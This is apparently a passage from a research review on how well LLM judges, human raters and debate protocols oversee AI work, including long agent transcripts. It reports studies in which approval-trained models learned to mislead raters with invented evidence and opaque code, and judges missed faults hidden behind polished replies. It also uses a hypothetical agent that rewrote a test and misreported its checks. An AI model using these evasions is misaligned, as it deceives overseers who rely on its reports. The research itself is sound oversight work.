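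### Padding and planted faults

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) extends paired edits to agents' work. KC starts with a correct trajectory, makes a worse copy and asks the judge which is better, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. In the padding test, the copy ends with repeated steps that add nothing, and KC measures bias by how often the judge prefers it. Another test inserts a call to a tool that does not exist. Others pass a tool the wrong value, for example by reversing a string or shifting a number, or leave out a value the tool needs. KC warns that a judge may prefer the trajectory that sounds smoother even when these values are wrong.

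KC reports results only for padded text answers, not for the agent tests. The one judge tested, a small Qwen 2.5 model, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. Each set of 40 came from only ten original answers, so the difference between languages could easily be chance. BabelJudge's overall reliability score includes no penalty for this bias unless a judge prefers padded answers more than half the time.

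Padding an agent's trajectory is harder than padding text because repeating an action can change the outcome. Reading a file twice is harmless, but sending a refund twice is an error, so a judge that rejects a trajectory padded this way may be responding to the error rather than the length.

### Why recall can mislead

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on faults planted in a simulated help desk for refunds. A script handles each request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. Mohammadi changed one step at a time and reran the script, so every faulty run had a matching clean run. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

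Two judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 14B. One saw only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Planted fault (50 runs each) | Reply-only judge: faulty runs flagged | Reply-only judge: increase over matching clean runs | Step-checking judge: faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% |
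| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunded more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 16 points | 18% |

The reply-only judge's recall, or hit rate, was 34% to 76% on the first four faults, but it could not have detected them because it received exactly the same text as for the clean runs. Instead, it objected to many replies that announced a refund. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund and 10 of 17 with a reduced one, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. Recall was highest on the two faults that can occur only in runs with a refund.

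Comparing recall with the judge's overall false-alarm rate does not solve the problem. The judge flagged 33% of all clean runs. Combined with its 76% recall on excessive refunds, this gives a d′ of about 1.1, which would suggest moderate sensitivity to a fault the judge could not see. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its own clean version:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{same run without the fault})$$

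Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with newer software for running the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the four faults fell to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 99% recall with the step-checking prompt by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

The larger model flagged none of the 100 clean runs when checking steps, so its success did not come from flagging runs indiscriminately. It had both more to read and different instructions, so Mohammadi tested these separately. When the judge saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, Δ on the four faults fell from 100 points to 69. It still flagged all 100 improper refunds, but only 32 of the 50 invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The judge left these faults unreported partly because it was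 following its instructions, but many real prompts also ask a judge to rate the final answer.

Although the judge checked each step, it caught only 9 of the 50 promises invented in the replies, and 8 of those 9 were the same offer of a €10 voucher. In one run that it missed, the reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no step mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with 92% confidence. The migration agent's claim to have double-checked the refund logic could get past a judge in the same way.

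Mohammadi also let the model act as the agent for 60 runs. Fixed rules found faults in 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, then stopped and sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. These misses are the study's closest example of a judge accepting work on appearance, though Mohammadi did not vary how finished the reply sounded. The runs were also all short, and both models date from 2024.

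### Defects in an ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automated judging with human review of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The conversations, each with five to nine user messages, came from automated test scenarios for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems and the automated quality gate caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

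According to Zhang and colleagues, the judge did best on defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did worse when it had to compare messages, for example to notice that the cart contained something the customer had not ordered, or that the agent had placed an order without clear confirmation. It caught almost none of the cases where a customer asked a few questions and then said "confirm my order", but the agent had lost track of which order they meant. Zhang and colleagues rate detection in words ("medium", "low") and do not give a catch rate for each type of defect.

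The judge's notes suggest a different explanation for many of the misses. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with confirmation or the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

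The gate's result of zero out of 23 therefore mostly reflects the software around the judge. The judge also wrote notes on more than half of the conversations, which Zhang and colleagues sorted by keyword, but these notes do not prove that the judge was accurate either.

### Labels that judges rarely mention

The other kind of paired edit changes a cue and leaves the work alone. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave judges two labeled responses. For example, one response might be labeled as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured the change in how often the judge chose the first response. They tested six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts.

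Judges preferred responses labelled as recent, or as the work of an educated, older or human author. On the creative texts, the date label shifted choices by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. The education label shifted them by 8 to 74 points, and labelling one response as human and the other as AI shifted them by 7 to 45. Gender and ethnicity labels had little consistent effect. Marioriyad and colleagues report average shifts of about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for creative texts. These are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the number of changed verdicts may be higher.

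On average, the judges mentioned the labels in 10% of their explanations for factual answers and 2% for creative texts. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were exceptions on factual answers, mentioning the date in 46% and 57% of explanations, but the date still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. They mentioned ethnicity in 25% and 46% of explanations, though it barely affected their choices. An explanation was therefore a poor guide to what had influenced the verdict, whether or not it mentioned the label.

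A date or a claim of expertise can be weak evidence of whether a factual answer is correct, so not all of this shift is an error. The labels also came from outside the text, unlike the tone of an agent's report.

### Tone, citations and padding

Confident wording raised people's ratings in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but it rarely misleads recent model judges on factual questions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers to sound certain and right answers to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99% of the time, and two open models did so about 92% and 93% of the time.

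Invented citations in the wrong answers misled the judges more. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B only 51%. Adding a warning about this bias to the prompt raised these figures to 91%, 83% and 75%. Yin and colleagues did not test the same answers without the edits, so the results don't show how much each cue reduced accuracy. The judges may also have known many of the answers, whereas most people in Steyvers and colleagues' study could not judge the questions they saw.

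If a study adds cues only to wrong answers, a judge that merely avoids a cue can appear to have good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues added some cues to either the better or the worse answer. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better answer, and the median rate for five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Cue | Judge | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
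|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Invented citation | 2026 models | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding | 2026 models | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone | 2026 models | 97% | 99% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations and padding, while the newer models penalised all three cues. The newer models were also much less sensitive to answer order. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o.

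Penalising a cue can be reasonable. Some of the citations were absurd, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about a bird leaving its nest, and a judge might be right to mark down an answer that included one. Yin and colleagues worked their citations into the text, which may be why theirs misled judges instead of lowering the answer's marks. In the tests of tone and padding, both answers reached the correct result and the better one was only clearer. Rewriting the clearer answer to sound angry or frightened may have made it less clear, so the fall from 97% to 30% probably overstates the effect of tone.

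The effect of length also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter answers, and GPT-4o was neutral. All five preferred the longer answer when the extra text contained real information. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suggests that judges are better at ignoring the length and order of answers when they reason before giving a verdict.

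*MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared people and models as judges of the same spoken conversations. The preference for longer responses was 12.9% among people and 17.3% among models. People showed almost no preference for the first or second response, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first by 4.7%. Nobody had edited the responses to differ only in length, so the longer ones may have been better. The gap between people and models is therefore more informative than either figure, and for length it is modest.

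### Close calls

If judges rely more on surface cues when the work is hard to judge, the same edit should have more effect on harder items. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested this by swapping the order of two texts. Judges compared school texts for readability, and teachers' ratings showed how far apart the texts were. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Nearly all its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever text came first, so random variation was not the main cause. All six judges were less consistent on close pairs, for both the school texts and a set of student essays.

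This result fits the weak form of the claim about surface cues. As with polish in the first section, a cue of constant weight changes more verdicts when the evidence is balanced, so the result does not show that the cue's weight increased.

Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in JEV and seven similar judges. For most cues, an edit reversed 30% of the verdicts that the model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90% confidence. An emotional tone or a citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

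Studies comparing types of task have produced differing results. The labels in Marioriyad and colleagues' study mattered more for creative texts than for factual answers. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that false claims of authority misled reasoning models more on factual questions than on general preferences, perhaps because the factual questions were more technical. Neither study varied difficulty within one kind of task.

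None of these studies tested the same change in tone, citations or padding on otherwise similar work of different lengths. Lukassen and colleagues came closest. In their analysis, the relative length of the two answers made no difference to how often verdicts changed. But two short answers can have the same relative length as two long ones, so their analysis does not test whether surface cues matter more when there is more to read.

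## Scalable-oversight experiments that vary length, time or difficulty

The paired edits in the last section show the effect of adding a misleading cue. Training on human approval can also add such cues unintentionally.

Scalable oversight is research on methods that let a weaker overseer judge work it could not judge well unaided. In most experiments, people or weaker models judge a stronger system's answers. Some of these experiments vary the time judges have, the amount they read or the difficulty of the questions.

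### Training on approval

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook some kinds of fault, training can favour those faults over the ones that raters notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now old. One answered questions from QuALITY, which are about passages of around 5,000 tokens, by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Raters had three minutes with each passage and argument. The other model solved programming problems. Raters had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. The 35 raters for the questions and 10 for the programs judged outputs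 from before and after training without knowing which was which.

The researchers used three training signals. Two were for the questions. One of these came from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The third signal, for the programs, was whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. False acceptance in the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

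| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

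Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. If we treat that share as constant, we can work out which outputs gained the extra approval. Let ΔA be the change in approval and ΔE the change in wrong verdicts, both as percentages of all outputs. Then

$$\Delta(\text{faulty and accepted}) = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \Delta(\text{correct and accepted}) = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

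For the programs, acceptance of faulty work rose by about 14 points and acceptance of correct work did not change. For the questions, acceptance of faulty work rose by 11 and 8 points, while acceptance of correct work fell by 5 points in one case and rose by 1 in the other. Greater leniency would have raised acceptance of correct work too, so the raters had mainly become worse at telling faulty work from correct work.

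The trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their causal errors were harder to spot. The model was also more convincing when it invented evidence or quoted it selectively. One rater accepted a wrong answer backed by invented figures because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

After training, the model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of following the code. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58%, but the rater accepted only the trained model's program.

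Training on approval favours whatever raters fail to check, even when the work looks less polished, as less readable code does. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are correct, 30% have an obvious fault that raters accept 10% of the time, and 30% have a hidden fault that they accept 80% of the time. Raters then accept 45% of the incorrect outputs. If the model cannot get more outputs right, training can still raise approval by replacing obvious faults with hidden ones. Once it has replaced them all, raters accept 80% of the incorrect outputs, although their habits have not changed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about AI-written safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They expect the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

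The result for programs was partly due to the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues found in a pilot that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and they chose the training signal to imitate this. The result with Chatbot Arena votes is more worrying because those votes came from ordinary users outside the experiment. By contrast, training on actual correctness made the models more accurate and much less misleading when they were wrong.

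Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Less effort therefore does not explain their mistakes. But Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits, so we don't know how many of the faults they missed raters would have caught with an hour for each output.

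### Debates with the text available

In a debate, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, and the judge can often ask it questions. In most experiments, the consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time. Supporters of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so that an opponent will expose faults the judge would have missed.

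The first tests on long texts were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and two possible answers to a question about it. Some workers also saw short quotations chosen to support each answer, and others saw the quotations together with written arguments. For the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with quotations and 72% with quotations and arguments, so adding arguments did not improve on quotations alone.

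In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Workers in the main experiment typically answered after about a minute, so the time limit may not have been what restricted their accuracy. Two minutes is also far too short to read 5,000 words.

This experiment also measured the effect of a surface cue, the length of an argument. For every 10 extra words in an argument, workers chose its answer 1.2 percentage points more often, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points. The pilot could have shown whether length sways people more when they have less time, but Parrish and colleagues report the effect of length only for the main experiment, where everyone had 90 seconds.

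The arguments in that experiment did not include rebuttals, which might explain why they didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added written rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. With the story and quotations, judges were right 75% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also had both rounds of arguments, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. They abstained on the rest, and the differences were not significant. Arguments seemed to make judges confidently wrong more often, but this tendency disappeared when the payment scheme rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

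### Debates with the text hidden

Later experiments, in which judges could no longer see the text, got better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debate team, and the judges decided when to end the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and fixed the debate at three rounds.

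| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% |

In the second study, people scored 60% and models 48% when they had neither the text nor any arguments. Debate helped in both studies when the debaters were good enough. The GPT-4 debaters in the first study often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with each other's points.

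Michael and colleagues also sorted the judges' mistakes into categories, and one mistake could belong to several. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in human debates and 25 in human consultancies. In 11 of the 24 debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, in 9 the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 6 the judge stopped after a single round. In 13 of the 25 consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

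Style accounted for fewer of the errors. The researchers attributed 3 of the wrong verdicts in debates to superficial behaviour and 2 to rhetoric, and in consultancies they attributed 2 to each. By this count, judges mostly went wrong because they missed evidence or never saw it. The count may understate the effect of style, since a judge who overlooks a clear argument may have been listening to the more fluent debater, and a transcript won't necessarily show that.

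Evidence was also the main problem in the other study. In debates, the most common reason for a wrong verdict was that the correct side argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, the most common reason was that the judge failed to get key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most persuasive. This lowered judges' accuracy in consultancies and raised it in debates. The consultancy result resembles Wen and colleagues' result from training on approval. In a debate, the same selection also strengthens the honest side, which can point to real passages in the story.

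*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)* describes a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19, with judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

Hiding the text from judges makes these experiments much less informative about long transcripts. In the study by Michael and colleagues, sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues capped each exchange at 900 words, partly because model judges tended to favour longer arguments. Judges therefore read roughly the same small amount however long the story was. They could not skim, lose their place or give up halfway, as an overseer with a two-thousand-step transcript can.

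Debate might still help overseers judge long transcripts. After the payments migration, one model could argue that the work was complete while another quoted the step in which the agent rewrote the test. The developer could then judge a page instead of the whole transcript. But the second model would have to find that step first, and Khan and colleagues leave open how well debate works when the evidence is much longer than a short story.

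In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on nine tasks, three of which came with an article. On those three, judges did better with debate than when they answered without the article, but no better than when they were given the article. Each whole article fit in a single prompt, so the result may differ for transcripts that are too long to read.

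On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate still beat consultancy on every task. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not, but they were considerably better at rejecting a wrong choice in debates.

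### More rounds and harder questions

Several of these studies varied the number of rounds. Kenton and colleagues found that this had little effect on model judges' accuracy, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy (2024)* reports that judges did as well after one turn of debate as after two. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges chose when to stop and presumably continued for longer when they were unsure, so their results can't show the effect of an extra round. The exchanges in all these studies were short, and adding a second round of a few paragraphs is a poor test of what happens when a transcript grows from fifty steps to two thousand.

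Difficulty mattered much more. In the self-play study, judges answered 82.5% of easy questions and 65.7% of hard ones correctly after a debate, compared with 73.5% and 56.7% after a consultancy. Having an opponent raised accuracy by 9 points at both levels of difficulty, but it did not reduce the 16.8-point drop from easy to hard questions.

In a third condition, the judge read a separate case for each answer, with neither side replying to the other. This worked almost as well as debate on easy questions (82.2%) but was nearly four points worse on hard ones (62.0%). Rebuttals may help most when a question is hard, although the gap is small. None of these comparisons varied the style of the arguments, so they can't show whether judges gave style more weight on the hard questions.

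### Checking an answer that is usually right

A debate gives the judge no reason to favour one side in advance. In ordinary oversight, however, people usually know the AI's answer and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies under these ordinary conditions in *Confirmation bias*. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and few participants knew much about any of them. The AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would also have scored 75%.

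In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after an open conversation with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's own accuracy.

People who read both sets of arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who had only the conversation, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. In an unplanned analysis, readers of both sets caught more of the model's mistakes. Explanations for both sides had a similar effect in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but mainly because they made people less willing to agree with the AI.

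The second study gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read a fixed written answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

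Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions likely to be useful, which may explain why giving participants the list didn't help. In the first of two waves of participants, those who received it did significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told people they could research for longer. Few people took the extra time, and because the researchers changed several things between waves, we can't tell why the difference disappeared.

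Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In their example question, the two proposed Lojban translations differ by one word, which means "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Someone who confirmed every other word in GPT-4's explanation would have found a lot of support for it without learning which translation was right. An overseer who checks twenty sound steps in a transcript may similarly become more confident.

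Besides confirmation bias, another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 answered incorrectly may also be ones on which web pages mislead people. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare how people's confidence in the same wrong answers changed with and without seeing GPT-4's reply, but ten people are too few for a reliable comparison.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, since people talking to a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest that people did well mainly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. People may also have talked for longer about harder questions, which would also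 make longer conversations less accurate.

### Splitting the work into smaller checks

If a whole transcript is too much to judge, an overseer could check small parts of it and combine the results. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when this should help a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, the person accepts the work only if it passes every check. With n equally demanding checks, their limits simplify to

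$$P(\text{accept faulty work}) \le \left[1 - h(1-u)\right]^n, \qquad P(\text{accept correct work}) \ge (rh)^n$$

Here h is the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, u is the chance that faulty work passes a correctly performed check, and r is the chance that the AI supplies what the check needs. Adding checks makes faulty work less likely to pass them all, but it also makes correct work more likely to fail one.

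In one example, a person checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) could redo the whole calculation or use a quick random test that exposes a wrong result at least half the time. The aim is to accept faulty work no more than 5% of the time and correct work at least 90% of the time. If the person has a 94% chance of redoing the calculation correctly, faulty work could get through 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. Five quick tests that together take the same effort reduce this to 3.3% and accept correct work at least 91% of the time.

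The advantage of the five quick tests depends on assumed values for how demanding each check is. When Zhang, Foster and Sedoc halved the assumed demand of the full calculation, it also met both targets. It then accepted faulty work at most 3.4% of the time, about the same limit as for the five quick tests, and passed correct work at least 97% of the time. They used no human data to choose between these assumed values.

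The quick test also works because any error in the product shows up in at least half of the possible tests. Most faults in an agent's transcript don't show up so widely. Suppose one step in a 2,000-step transcript is faulty and the overseer checks steps at random without repeats. The overseer would need 1,900 checks, nearly the whole transcript, for a 95% chance of including the faulty step. If each check also had a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting sound work, only 15% of correct runs would pass all 1,900.

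Checking results can be much more efficient than checking steps. If an error in the migration had corrupted 10% of the customer records, the developer would need to compare only 29 random records with the originals to have a 95% chance of finding a corrupted one. A random sample could still easily miss a fault that affects only one rare type of refund.

Small checks can also be unreliable. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Mohammadi's step-checking model judge did much better on planted faults, but it was given the whole trajectory and clear rules to check against.

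Bowkis and colleagues argue that some parts of a task will remain hard to judge however finely people divide it. They are mainly concerned with research on whether an AI system is safe, where one of the smaller questions might be how far an experiment's results on one model apply to another. Experts can disagree about this even when they understand every step of the experiment. In a database migration, the equivalent might be whether a changed test still checks what the developer cares about. Splitting the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

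They also point out that separate pieces of evidence may share a flaw. If ten checks each have a 30% chance of missing a fault and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If all ten depend on the same rewritten test, they may miss it together 30% of the time. The limits from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc hold only if each check has a known chance of exposing the fault, whatever the earlier checks found. Ten checks based on one bad test would not meet that condition.
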